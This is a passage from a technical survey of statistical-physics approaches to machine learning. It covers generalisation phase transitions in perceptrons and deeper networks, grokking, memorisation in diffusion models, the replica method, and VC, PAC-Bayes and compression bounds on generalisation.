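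The gap can be wider for other rules. Barbier and colleagues also study a "symmetric door", a perceptron with ±1 weights whose answer depends on whether the absolute value of the weighted sum exceeds a cut-off. When the cut-off makes both answers equally common, the optimal error drops from that of guessing to zero at α = 1. No rule with ±1 weights can be learned perfectly from fewer examples, because N such weights contain N bits and each label supplies at most one. Message passing needs α = 1.566 to reach zero error. A neural network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, even with much more data. For a ±1 network with two hidden units, *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* finds that perfect generalisation is possible from α = 1.54, while message passing achieves it from α = 1.99.

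### Jumps with continuous weights

Generalisation can also jump in a perceptron with continuous weights. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues, 2026) studies one whose output alternates between +1 and −1 as the weighted sum grows. The design comes from quantum circuits, but an ordinary computer can simulate it, and the effects come from the periodic output alone.

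When the answer alternates at a low frequency, learning is gradual, as in an ordinary perceptron. Above a frequency of about 1.944, the error drops suddenly as examples are added. At a frequency of 3, the drop comes at 3.21 examples per weight, where the overlap with the teacher rises from 0.006 to 0.968 and the error falls from almost exactly 50% to 19%. The error then declines smoothly, and when the number of examples per weight, α, is large, it is about 0.625/α at any frequency.

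Generalisation can improve suddenly because a student only slightly aligned with the teacher may do no better than chance. This happens when the teacher's answer alternates many times over the range of typical inputs. Students near the teacher do much better, but there are few of them. The threshold for the jump grows only logarithmically with the frequency ω of this alternation, while the metastable state lasts until about 0.41 exp(ω²)/ω⁴ examples per weight. At ω = 4, the two thresholds are about 3.9 and 14,000 examples per weight. Between them, the data nearly determine the teacher, but message passing that starts with no information about the teacher performs close to chance. Both thresholds come from the replica method, which has not been proved for this model.

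### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Large networks often improve smoothly with more data, following a power law. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) shows that this smooth curve can consist of many jumps. Their teacher network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit detects one feature, a direction in the input. The features differ in how strongly they affect the output.

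A feature becomes learnable when the number of examples per input dimension, times the square of the feature's strength, is large enough relative to the noise, which includes the error from features not yet learned. The best possible student's overlap with the feature is zero below this threshold and jumps when the threshold is reached.

If the strength of the i-th feature is proportional to 1/i, the number of learnable features grows as the square root of the number of examples n. Quadrupling n therefore makes twice as many features learnable. The error is proportional to the number of learnable features divided by n, so quadrupling n halves it. The error falls as 1/√n until the student has learned every feature, and as 1/n after that. Each jump is too small to visibly change the overall curve.

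The derivation is heuristic, and Nguyen and Barbier check it with simulations of the posterior that start from the teacher's own learnable features. The simulations confirm which features the data determine. They don't show that training would find those features, because each jump can have its own metastable state, where training could get stuck. Students trained by an ordinary method followed the same power laws when their width was close to the number of learnable features, with a small gap at the weakest features.

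*Statistical physics of deep learning* predicts that deeper networks have more transitions, one for each layer, at which the student's units begin to specialise, matching individual units of the teacher. Whether practical algorithms get past these transitions depends on the target, particularly on whether its output weights are discrete. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that specialisation in two-layer networks can be hard for training algorithms to reach.

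### Is a steep curve a transition?

Calculations for these models assume infinite size. Experiments use finite networks and tasks, so a steep curve at one size could be a smooth change that happens quickly. Varying the size, as with protein chains, can show whether the change gets sharper.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this test to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and generalises only much later. They trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo a prime p, using a fraction of the p² possible sums, and treated p as the size of the system. They measured how concentrated the variation in the network's internal representations was in its five strongest directions, rather than measuring accuracy.

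The change from diffuse to concentrated representations became sharper as the prime p grew. At the transition, one statistic should have the same value for every p. This happened at a training fraction of about 0.39, and at 0.42 in a closer study with primes up to 397. The variation between training runs kept growing with p, which fits a real transition much better than a smooth change, where the variation would level off.

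Bi and colleagues could not tell whether the transition is a jump. For the largest primes, the same statistic was strongly negative, which is one sign of a jump. But at a jump some runs should end in each state, and the results of 50 runs formed one cluster instead of two. They also kept the network size fixed, so its capacity could become the limiting factor for much larger primes.

Sudden improvement over training time has a related explanation, based on metastability. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies linear networks learning two independent patterns. When data are few, the networks learn one pattern and stay in that state for a long time, until training noise moves them out of it and both training and test errors drop. These networks cannot memorise their examples, so the delay does not require memorisation.

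### Memorising or generalising in diffusion models

A competition between entropy and cost also arises in models that generate images. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. With a finite training set, the mathematically ideal way to do this reproduces one of the training images, which raises the question of why trained models produce new ones.

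In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) analyse a model that estimates each pixel from only part of the noisy image, such as a small patch around it. The model calculates the posterior probability that each training image was the source of that part, then averages the training images' values at that pixel, weighted by these probabilities. The hypotheses here are the training images, so adding examples adds hypotheses.

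Let I be the mutual information between the patch and the original image, a measure of how much the patch reveals. Roughly, any other training image fits the patch as well as the true source with probability exp(−I), so among n training images about n exp(−I) others fit. The model memorises when this number is far below one, because the posterior concentrates on a single image, and generalises when it is large, because the model averages over many images. For I = 12, the number is 0.3 with 50,000 training images and 3 with 500,000. Hunt and colleagues prove that, in the limit of many images and large patches, the entropy of the posterior is ln n − I when this is positive and zero otherwise. The boundary is therefore at ln n = I, where the entropy reaches zero continuously but its slope changes abruptly.

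They measured the posterior entropy for patches of 5 × 5 pixels at various noise levels. On artificial data, for which they could calculate or estimate I, the results followed the formula. On two sets of photographs they could only calculate an upper limit for I, and the results were consistent with it.

The boundary also explains why patch size is a compromise. A larger patch gives more information for removing noise, but the model starts copying when I reaches ln n. The best patch size is therefore close to the boundary, and it shrinks as the noise decreases. For images whose statistics are the same at every scale, as is nearly true of natural images, the data needed to avoid memorising do not grow with image size.

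*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes the change in terms of an energy landscape. With few examples, each training image has its own isolated basin, and these basins shrink as the training set grows.

Hunt and colleagues compared their model with two common types of trained network on four image datasets. After 10 to 30 passes through the data, the model predicted individual generated images well, with r² around 0.9, but it was less accurate after that. The theory leaves out preferences that come from a network's architecture or the training process.

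## Can the random training set be replaced by its average?

For the ±1 perceptron, a few rare training sets leave so many surviving students that the average number is far larger than the typical number. A learner sees one training set, so a theory of the typical learner needs a quantity that has nearly the same value for almost every set.

Z varies too much between training sets for its average to be typical, because each example multiplies Z by a factor and small differences between factors compound into enormous ones. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and in a large system ln Z per weight hardly varies from one training set to the next, a property physicists call self-averaging. Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon tested for self-averaging in simulations in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* and found that the variance of the generalisation error between training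 sets vanished as the number of inputs grew.

The quenched average is ⟨ln Z⟩, where the brackets now mean an average over training sets. The annealed average is ln⟨Z⟩, which is much easier to calculate. The names come from metallurgy, where quenching a hot metal freezes its impurities in place and annealing gives them time to move.

Suppose a system of N units has Z = exp(N) with probability exp(−N/2), and Z = 1 otherwise. For N = 20, the large value is 485 million and occurs about once in 22,000 draws, which raises the average of Z to about 22,000. The annealed value is the log of this average divided by N, which is ln(22,000)/20, or about ½. The quenched value is the average of ln Z divided by N, which is exp(−N/2). This is about 0.00005 here and goes to zero as N grows. Almost every draw has ln Z = 0, so the quenched value is the typical one.

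The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality ⟨ln Z⟩ is never greater than ln⟨Z⟩. The annealed average therefore overestimates how probable the data are for a typical learner and underestimates the free energy. The inequality does not determine whether the predicted generalisation error is too high or too low, because that depends on how ln Z changes with the number of examples. The annealed estimate of the error was too low for the earlier class of 1,021 rules if the nearly right rules all made the same mistakes, but it is too high for the perceptron.

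Averaging the energy instead, which Bialek and colleagues also call annealed, makes ln Z too low, because ln Z is a convex function of the energies. For 100 tosses of a fair coin and a uniform prior, with Z measured relative to the likelihood of the truth, averaging the energy gives ln Z = −2.08, compared with −1.59 for the quenched average and 0 for the annealed average. The annealed average is 0 for any number of tosses because averaging Z adds up the learner's probabilities for every possible sequence. These sum to 1, so the logarithm is 0.

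### How good is the annealed approximation?

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby tested the annealed approximation in their 1992 paper by comparing it with the exact replica theory of several perceptrons. The approximation gives each hypothesis the weight ⟨exp(−β × loss)⟩ⁿ, where the average is over one random example. The energies then don't depend on which examples were drawn, so the calculation balances entropy against energy, as in the shell count of Haussler and colleagues. The approximation becomes exact in the high-temperature limit.

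Seung and colleagues found the approximation very good for realisable rules. An earlier version of the work, *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1991), also compared the approximation with Monte Carlo simulations of perceptrons with discrete weights. The approximation was quantitatively accurate at high temperatures and qualitatively right at low ones.

The perceptron with continuous weights shows how accurate the approximation is. For large N, the share of students with error ε is roughly sin(πε)^N, and on average a fraction (1 − ε)ⁿ of them fit all n examples. The product is largest where α = π(1 − ε)/tan(πε), so the error is about 1/α when α is large. The exact calculation in *Generalisation and the Risk-Entropy Curve* (Belcher, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett, 2022) gives 0.625/α. The table compares the two results for a student drawn at random from those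 that fit the data.

| Error of the student | Examples per weight, annealed | Examples per weight, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 18.8 | 12.4 |
| 1% | 99 | 62 |

The annealed curve has the right shape, but it overestimates the data needed to reach an error of 20% by about a third and the data needed to reach 1% by almost 60%.

The gap arises because a typical training set eliminates more of the poor students than the average suggests. With 100 weights and 600 examples, the share of students with 10% error that survive averages 0.9⁶⁰⁰, or e⁻⁶³, but is typically about e⁻⁸¹, tens of millions of times smaller. The average is higher because a few training sets eliminate very little. Belcher and colleagues explain the gap by writing the logarithm of the surviving share as a sum with one term per example, which makes it roughly normal, with a variance σ² that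 grows in proportion to n. The average share then exceeds the typical one by a factor of exp(σ²/2). Their argument treats the terms as independent, which is not quite right, since what an example eliminates depends on which students the earlier ones left.

Belcher and colleagues also tried the annealed approximation on a convolutional network with 1.1 million weights that recognises handwritten digits. A Monte Carlo sampler drew weights with probability proportional to (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the network's error on held-out images. Networks trained in the usual way on n examples did much better than the approximation predicted. Fluctuations between training sets may explain part of the gap. But they could not be sure that the sampler had reached equilibrium, and ordinary training does not necessarily pick at random among the networks that fit the training set.

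### Why it fails for unrealisable rules

Seung and colleagues found that the annealed approximation, like the high-temperature limit, generally gets the learning curves of unrealisable rules wrong. A simple case shows how large the error can be. Suppose a learner estimates a constant w from numbers that are 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, with loss (w − x)² and β = 1. No constant matches every example, and the mean, w = 1, has the least expected loss.

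A typical sample of ten examples contains one 10. The total loss is then 100 for w = 0 and 90 for w = 1, so the learner favours w = 1 by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The annealed weight per example is 0.9 for w = 0 and 0.9/e for w = 1, so over ten examples the approximation favours w = 0 by the same factor. The discrepancy grows with more data, because the annealed average comes almost entirely from training sets that contain no 10, and these become rarer. With 100 examples, only about one training set in 38,000 contains no 10.

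### The replica method

The replica method, which Gardner used for the perceptron, calculates the quenched average from averages of powers of Z. It starts from the identity

ln Z = lim (Zᵏ − 1)/k as k → 0.

For Z = 5 and k = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.62, and ln 5 is 1.61. The calculation for a perceptron with noiseless labels goes as follows.

1. For a whole number k, Zᵏ is the partition function of k copies of the student, or replicas, that face the same training set. It is the chance that k students drawn independently from the prior all fit every example.
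2. Averaging over training sets makes the copies interact. The examples are independent, so the average of Zᵏ for k given students is the n-th power of the chance that all k get one random example right. Two students with 10% error are both right 90% of the time if they err on the same inputs, but only 80% of the time if they never err together. Similar students are therefore more likely to survive together.
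3. With random inputs, this chance depends only on the overlap R of each student with the teacher and the overlap q between each pair of students. We can group the sets of k students by these overlaps and count each group. For large N, the group with the best balance of entropy and cost dominates.
4. The simplest assumption is that every pair of copies has the same overlap q. This is called replica symmetry. It turns the result into a formula in which k can take any value.
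5. Letting k go to zero gives the typical values of R and q. At k = 1 the formula gives the annealed average.

For the perceptron, q = R, so the angle between two random rules that fit the data equals the angle between each of them and the teacher. This is because the teacher also fits the data, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from the others. With six examples per weight, both angles are 18 degrees.

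A majority vote among all the perceptrons that fit the training examples classifies like a single perceptron with overlap √q. At α = 6 examples per weight, its error is 7.1%, compared with 10% for one of those perceptrons picked at random. For large α, Buhot and colleagues give errors of 0.625/α for the random pick and 0.442/α for the vote. The maximum-margin perceptron, whose dividing plane is as far as possible from the nearest examples, has an error of 0.5005/α. Buhot and colleagues also simulated a single perceptron trained to match the vote, and the results agreed with the theory once they extrapolated to infinitely many inputs.

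### When the copies are not alike

Each example cuts the perceptron's weight space in two and rules out one side. The remaining students therefore form a single convex region, and one overlap, q, describes any pair of them. If the best students instead form separate clusters, two from the same cluster overlap more than two from different clusters, so a single q can't describe every pair. This is called replica symmetry breaking, and Giorgio Parisi showed in 1979 how to handle it in spin glasses by dividing the copies into groups, the groups into smaller groups, and so on.

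Unrealisable rules often require this. Seung and colleagues found that such rules can have true spin-glass phases, with many minima separated by high barriers. In *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feedforward Neural Networks*, the entropy calculated with replica symmetry always becomes negative at some number of examples. That is impossible for networks with discrete weights, because their entropy is the logarithm of a number of networks, which cannot be negative unless there are none.

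Replica symmetry can also fail without such an obvious warning. When a perceptron with continuous weights is fitted to many random labels, its lowest possible error rate is about ½(1 − C/√α) for some constant C. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* gets this form from statistical learning theory and finds that the replica calculation reproduces it only if the symmetry breaks. The thesis leaves open whether C can be calculated exactly.

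### What has been proved

The method's weak point is the step from whole numbers of copies to zero copies. This step fails for the system with Z = exp(N) or 1, where ⟨Zᵏ⟩ is almost exactly 1 + exp(N(k − ½)). For any whole k the exponential dominates, so ln⟨Zᵏ⟩/N approaches k − ½. Dividing by k and letting k go to zero gives minus infinity, but the correct answer is 0. The formula derived from whole numbers doesn't apply when k is below ½, because the 1 dominates there instead. Letting k go to zero first, at fixed N, gives the right answer. Physicists take the large-N limit first because the calculation is tractable only when N is large.

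For two decades, the evidence for the replica method was that its answers agreed with simulations. In 2003 Francesco Guerra proved that Parisi's formula for the standard spin-glass model is a bound on its free energy, and in 2006 Michel Talagrand proved that the bound is exact. Neither proof uses replicas. Guerra changed the model continuously into a simpler one and tracked the sign of the change in free energy.

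Proofs about learning also appeared in this period. *Spherical perceptron as a storage memory with limited errors* (2013) notes that many of Gardner's results remained conjectures for years and that mathematicians had since proved some of them. In 2003, Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved Gardner's formula for the volume of weights that store random patterns, in the range where those weights form a convex region.

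Barbier and colleagues proved the replica formula for generalised linear models, publishing the full proof in 2019. These models, which include perceptrons and linear regression, pass one weighted sum of the inputs through a function that may be noisy. The proof requires random inputs with independent components and a Bayes-optimal student, which knows everything about how the teacher was generated except its weights. As in the perceptron, the teacher is then statistically the same as another student, which rules out replica symmetry breaking. The proven errors agree with the earlier replica predictions. For a perceptron with continuous weights, some of them zero, the best possible error falls smoothly with α, and message passing reaches it at every α.

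The proof does not cover a student that assumes the wrong noise level, or one that minimises training error on a rule it cannot represent. These are the cases where symmetry breaking is most likely.

### Networks with several layers

Counting the students at each overlap is much harder in a network whose hidden layers are about as wide as its input than in a perceptron, because the student is a set of large matrices instead of a single list of weights. *Statistical physics of deep learning* does this count for such networks when they are trained on about as many examples as they have weights. It assumes independent Gaussian inputs, outputs produced by a teacher network with random weights, and a Bayes-optimal student with the same architecture as the teacher.

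The main assumption is that, for the same new input, the outputs of several students drawn from the posterior are jointly Gaussian. The paper tests this on a network with 300 inputs, 150 hidden units and 270,000 examples. The moment generating function of the joint distribution of teacher and student outputs differed from the prediction by 1.5% on average.

For some networks, the derivation also replaces the true distribution of a matrix built from the student's weights with a simpler one that has the same second moments. With one hidden layer, this step is unnecessary if the activation function has no quadratic component, as with tanh, and the paper conjectures that its formula is then exact. It does not claim this for ReLU, which has a quadratic component. For a purely quadratic activation, the theory can be checked against a rigorous result by others. When the network has fewer hidden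 units than inputs, the theory's equations predict that the student matches individual units of the teacher, but the rigorous result shows that it does not. The two free energies differ by at most about 1%, and the paper leaves open whether the theory is wrong or its numerical solution is too imprecise.

In simulations with 150 to 200 inputs, the predicted errors closely matched those of students that a Monte Carlo sampler drew from the posterior. But the sampler started from the teacher's weights. When it started from random weights, it quickly reached the error that the theory assigns to a metastable state and stopped improving. If the teacher's output weights took only a few values, the time to escape this state grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

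For activations with no quadratic component, the paper relaxes its assumption about the inputs, and the theory needs only their covariance. The paper tests this on photographs of handwritten digits, shrunk to 12 × 12 pixels and labelled by a random teacher network rather than by digit. The predictions matched the simulations except when there were few examples. The paper attributes the mismatch to a handful of directions in which the images vary far more than in the rest. For ReLU, structured inputs are an unsolved problem.

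Similar calculations exist for networks that learn without labels. Thériault's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2024/2025), studies restricted Boltzmann machines, in which connections run only between visible and hidden neurons. If the teacher's weights are uncorrelated, the student's performance does not depend on the number of hidden units. A student with more hidden units than it needs uses only some of them, and the rest stay uncorrelated with the teacher. If the teacher's weights are correlated, the student learns them in increasingly detailed stages as the amount of data grows.

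Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, keeps the training set fixed instead of averaging over training sets, and lets the network's width grow in proportion to the number of examples. For a one-hidden-layer network that predicts a number, this gives a closed formula for the generalisation error in terms of the data at hand, with no assumption about a teacher. For deeper networks, the partition function is only approximate.

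## How does the analogy compare with worst-case bounds, and what does it assume?

Statistical mechanics predicts the error of a typical learner on one specified problem. Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began around 1970, gives an upper bound on the error that holds for every data distribution and every target.

### A ceiling for every source

The worst-case bound depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the hypothesis class can label in every possible way. A perceptron with N weights has d = N. Suppose a learner picks a rule with the fewest training errors. If the class contains the target, the learner's error is, with high confidence, at most about d/n, leaving out logarithmic factors. If the class does not contain the target, the error exceeds that of the best available rule by at most about √(d/n). With d = 100 and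 n = 10,000, these figures are 1% and 10%. Learning is slower when no rule is perfect because one mistake no longer eliminates a rule, so the learner has to compare error rates, and chance shifts each measured rate by an amount proportional to 1/√n.

Haussler and colleagues point out that these are essentially the best bounds that hold for all sources, since every class has some source on which learning is about that slow. But the slow source can differ at each n. Take a class with d = 11, and a source that gives ten of the eleven points a probability of 1% each and the last point the other 90%. A coin flip fixes each point's label. Once the learner has seen the common point, its expected error is 5% × 0.99ⁿ, because it can only guess the labels of rare points it has not seen. The error is 1.8% after 100 examples and 0.03% after 500. A source designed to be hard at n = 500 would give each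 rare point a probability of about 0.2%, making the error at 500 examples 0.37%. Repeating this for every n gives a worst case of about 0.18(d − 1)/n. Each of these sources has an exponential learning curve, and the 1/n form comes only from choosing a different source for each n.

A sudden drop in a typical learning curve is therefore compatible with VC theory. Martin and Mahoney note that a quantity with a smooth upper bound need not be smooth itself. For example, the ±1 perceptron has a VC dimension of at most N, because it has only 2^N rules, and its typical error falls to zero at 1.249 examples per weight, where d/n is still 0.8.

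The bounds are also vacuous when n is smaller than d, because they allow an error of 100%. Haussler and colleagues cite experiments on handwritten digits in which networks generalised well from considerably fewer examples than they had weights. Vapnik conjectured that back-propagation can reach only a limited part of the class, so the effective dimension is much smaller.

### The free energy as a minimum

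A partition function can also give a guarantee that holds for every source, without assuming a large system or a particular target. The starting point is an identity that is true of any fixed training set. Let p be the prior, let q be any other distribution over hypotheses, and let G be the Gibbs distribution, G(w) = p(w) exp(−βn Lₙ(w))/Z. The divergence of q from G is

KL(q‖G) = Σ q ln(q/G) = KL(q‖p) + βn Lₙ(q) + ln Z,

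where Lₙ(q) is the training loss averaged over q. Rearranging gives

βn Lₙ(q) + KL(q‖p) = −ln Z + KL(q‖G).

A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the left side is at least −ln Z for every q and equals −ln Z when q is the Gibbs distribution. In physics, the same identity implies that the Boltzmann distribution minimises the free energy ⟨E⟩ − TS.

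In the earlier threshold problem, the learner had four examples from a source that flips one label in ten, and 22 of the 100 thresholds agreed with all four examples. With log loss and β = 1, four choices of q compare as follows.

| Distribution q | Total training loss | KL from the prior | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior itself | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| One threshold that fits every example | 0.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
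| The 22 that fit, equally weighted | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| The Gibbs distribution | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The Gibbs distribution accepts a higher training loss than the 22 best thresholds have, in return for staying closer to the prior.

### A guarantee from the same identity

PAC-Bayes bounds turn this identity into a statement about new data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) traces them to work by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson and to the first bounds of this type, which David McAllester proved. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, use a simple version due to Olivier Catoni. In the notation used here, with probability at least 1 − δ over training sets,

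L(q) ≤ Lₙ(q) + [KL(q‖p) + ln(1/δ)]/(βn) + β/8

for every distribution q at once. L(q) is the expected loss on a new example, averaged over q. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, the n examples must be independent draws from one source, and the modeller must fix the prior p and the number β before seeing them. The proof has four steps.

1. Take one hypothesis w with expected loss L(w). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent numbers, says that exp(βn(L(w) − Lₙ(w))) averages at most exp(β²n/8) over training sets.
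2. Average this exponential over the prior and call the result Y. Because the prior does not depend on the training set, the two averages can go in either order, so the mean of Y over training sets is also at most exp(β²n/8).
3. Y is positive, so the chance that it exceeds its mean by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.
4. Y is a partition function with energy Lₙ − L, so the identity gives ln Y ≥ βn(L(q) − Lₙ(q)) − KL(q‖p) for every q. Combining this with the limit on Y and dividing by βn gives the bound.

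Since the bound covers every q, the learner can choose q after seeing the data. The part that depends on q is βn Lₙ(q) + KL(q‖p), divided by βn, so the Gibbs distribution gives the lowest bound:

L(G) ≤ [−ln Z + ln(1/δ)]/(βn) + β/8.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example with two predictors and 500 examples. One predictor makes no training errors, the other gets half the examples wrong, and the prior gives each a probability of ½. With β = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, Z is almost exactly ½, so −ln Z is 0.69 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00. The bound is 3.69/100 + 0.025, or 6.2%. The average training error under the prior is 25%.

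The bound is looser because it covers every source. For the class with one correct rule, 20 rules with an error of 0.1 and 1,000 that guess, all with equal prior probabilities, it is about 10% after 500 examples, even at the best β. By the shell count, which uses the true error of each rule, 51 examples were enough for 90% confidence that only the correct rule was left.

### The density of states again

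Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that, for a large family of PAC-Bayes bounds, the best guarantee depends only on n, δ and how much prior probability lies at each level of training error. This distribution of prior probability is a density of states, measured on the training set. The number of parameters affects the guarantee only through this density.

The result also shows how much the prior has to contribute. To certify an error of 1.5% from 60,000 examples with δ = 0.035, Catoni's bound requires the prior to put at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² of its probability on predictors with a training error below 1.65%. Even a prior that sorts handwritten digits into 20 pure clusters and then labels the clusters at random puts only 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ on such predictors.

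Researchers often get around this by training the prior on part of the data and computing the bound on the rest. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared 14 published bounds of this kind with the guarantee from testing the prior on the held-out data, and the test gave the tighter guarantee in 13 cases. They conclude that such bounds confirm that a network generalises but give little insight into why.

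### Catoni's thermodynamics

*Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification: The Thermodynamics of Statistical Learning* (Catoni, 2007) develops this approach at length. It defines a free energy by averaging the Boltzmann factor over both the prior and the training sets before taking the logarithm. This annealed average can mispredict typical behaviour because rare training sets dominate it, but it is safe in a bound, where those training sets can only loosen the guarantee.

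Catoni also assigns an effective temperature to any learner that outputs a random hypothesis. It is the temperature at which a Gibbs distribution built from the hypotheses' expected errors has the same average expected error as the learner. He shows how to estimate this temperature from data and uses it to construct a learner whose error falls at the best possible rate in n, under standard conditions that need not be known in advance.

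Catoni's numerical example is one fixed rule that gets 20% of 1,000 examples wrong. With 99% confidence, its expected error is at most 24.02%, whereas the simpler formula above gives 24.8% at best. The improvement comes from using the exact distribution of yes-or-no errors instead of Hoeffding's inequality. He advises people with small samples to try the simplest bounds first, because the more sophisticated ones have worse constants and help only when n is large.

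### Bounds from the temperature alone

Maurer (2024), in *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms*, gets a guarantee from how weakly the learner depends on any one example. A Hamiltonian, in physics, is the function that gives a system's energy. Maurer considers any learner that draws a hypothesis w with probability proportional to p(w) exp(H(w)), where H depends on the training set. Suppose that replacing one example changes H(w) by at most c for every w. Each Boltzmann factor then changes by a factor of at most exp(c), so ln Z changes by at most c, and the logarithm of each probability changes by at most 2c. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

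expected loss − training loss ≤ c + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For a Gibbs learner, c = β (Maurer uses β for the product written here as βn). With 10,000 examples, β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the gap between training and expected loss is at most 2.2%, however large the hypothesis class is. The theorem also applies, with a different c, to learners that add random noise to the output of an ordinary algorithm.

At β = 1 the bound exceeds 100%. No bound that depends only on temperature can be much tighter there, because it must also hold for random labels. A large network at low temperature can fit random labels perfectly, but its error on new ones is 50%.

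Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, therefore lets the bound depend on the data. The penalty is roughly ln(1/φ)/n, where φ is the share of the prior on hypotheses that fit the training set about as well as the chosen one. All the other hypotheses that fit well tighten the bound for the chosen one, even those in distant parts of parameter space. For handwritten digits, a test error of 1% with 10,000 training examples implies a φ of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. That share may well be realistic, but it is too small to measure by sampling from the prior, and Maurer says that the bound seems incomputable.

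### Networks that can fit random labels

The problem of random labels became prominent when Zhang and colleagues showed that standard deep networks can memorise them. Training could evidently reach functions that fit pure noise, which weakened the hope that it is confined to a small, safe part of the hypothesis class. Common forms of regularisation, which discourage complex solutions, did not prevent memorisation, and only stopping training early had a substantial effect.

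Martin and Mahoney explain this behaviour with statistical mechanics, contrasting networks with a support vector machine that is 90% accurate. Someone who randomises 10% of its labels expects to be able to tune it to about 80% accuracy in both training and testing. For networks, they use two controls, load (effective data relative to model size) and temperature. Plotting one against the other gives a diagram in which sharp boundaries separate regions of good and poor generalisation. Random labels lower the load, which can move the network across a boundary while its training error stays near zero.

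Perceptrons with the same training error can have very different test errors. A perceptron with 100 inputs can usually fit 180 random labels, but its error on new labels is 50%. If a teacher perceptron supplies the 180 labels, a typical perceptron that fits them has a test error of about 26%. The VC dimension is 100 in both cases.

Martin and Mahoney later pointed to supporting experiments by other groups. Liao and colleagues, for instance, produced networks with the same training loss but very different test losses, either by first training on partly corrupted labels or by starting from larger random weights. Martin and Mahoney interpret the first method as lowering the load and the second as raising the temperature. But they warn that real networks have many more controls, which can interact. Their account is also hard to refute, because the diagram is schematic and nobody can locate a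 real network on it before seeing whether the network generalises.

Learning theorists responded by looking for guarantees that depend on the training set. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, start from the integral that samplers use to compute the evidence, in which −ln Z is the area under the curve of average training loss against βn. If the learner draws a hypothesis with no training errors, then with probability at least 1 − δ

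expected error ≤ 2[A + ln(2√n/δ)]/n,

where A is the area. In the example with two predictors and 500 examples, A is 0.69 and the bound is 3.0%, about half of Catoni's.

The area is smaller for real labels than for random ones. Low-temperature learners fit both, but at high temperature the training error falls much faster for real labels. For random yes-or-no labels the area has to be large. The shares of the prior that fit each of the 2ⁿ possible labellings add up to one, so the average share is 2⁻ⁿ, and at low temperature the average A is at least n ln 2. With 2,000 examples that is 1,386, which puts the bound well above 100%, as it should be for labels that can't be predicted.

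Maurer and colleagues tested this with Langevin dynamics, including on a network of 400,000 weights trained on 2,000 handwritten digits. On three image datasets, the bounds were close to the test error for true labels and stayed above it for random ones. The bounds are not strict guarantees, because known results on how fast Langevin dynamics approaches the Gibbs distribution are too weak for networks of this size. The researchers therefore calibrated the areas with a run on random labels, for which the true error is ½. Even so, the result supports a testable version of Martin and Mahoney's claim, since the training error at high temperature predicts the test error at low temperature.

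### How far the bounds reach

VC bounds and many PAC-Bayes bounds on the weights are vacuous for large language models, according to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025). The bounds that do work mostly rely on compression. If the prior gives a model with a code of B bits a probability of 2⁻ᴮ, then a learner that outputs that one model has KL = B ln 2. Putting this into Catoni's bound with the best β gives

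expected loss ≤ training loss + √([B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)]/(2n)).

A model with a short description cannot have overfitted much. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a certified error of 40.9% for an image classifier on the ImageNet dataset, which is far lower than the error from guessing among 1,000 classes but much higher than the actual error of such networks. It also lists a certificate for the language model LLaMA2. Most of these results apply to a compressed or randomised version of the network, not to the one people use.

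*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the best bounds so far for language models with up to billions of parameters. Prequential coding, an older method, encodes the training data with the model as it learns, and for a Bayesian learner the code length is −ln Z. Most of that length is the entropy of the text, which doesn't depend on the model's complexity.

Requential coding removes the entropy. A student model generates candidate training data from its own distribution, a teacher model trained on real data selects which candidate the student trains on, and the code records only the selections. When the two models' distributions are similar, recording a selection takes almost no bits. Anyone with the code can rerun the training and recover the student exactly.

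The code came to roughly one bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of computing power. The certified gap between training and test loss per token is

C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where C is the code length per training token in natural units, V is the vocabulary size and Σ measures how much the loss varies. With one bit per parameter and 50,257 possible tokens, the gap is at least 0.64. With four bits per parameter, the compression behind the previous best bounds, it is at least 2.0. The code also grew more slowly than the number of parameters, so the bound tightened as models got larger. If the trend continues, the certified gap will shrink to zero.

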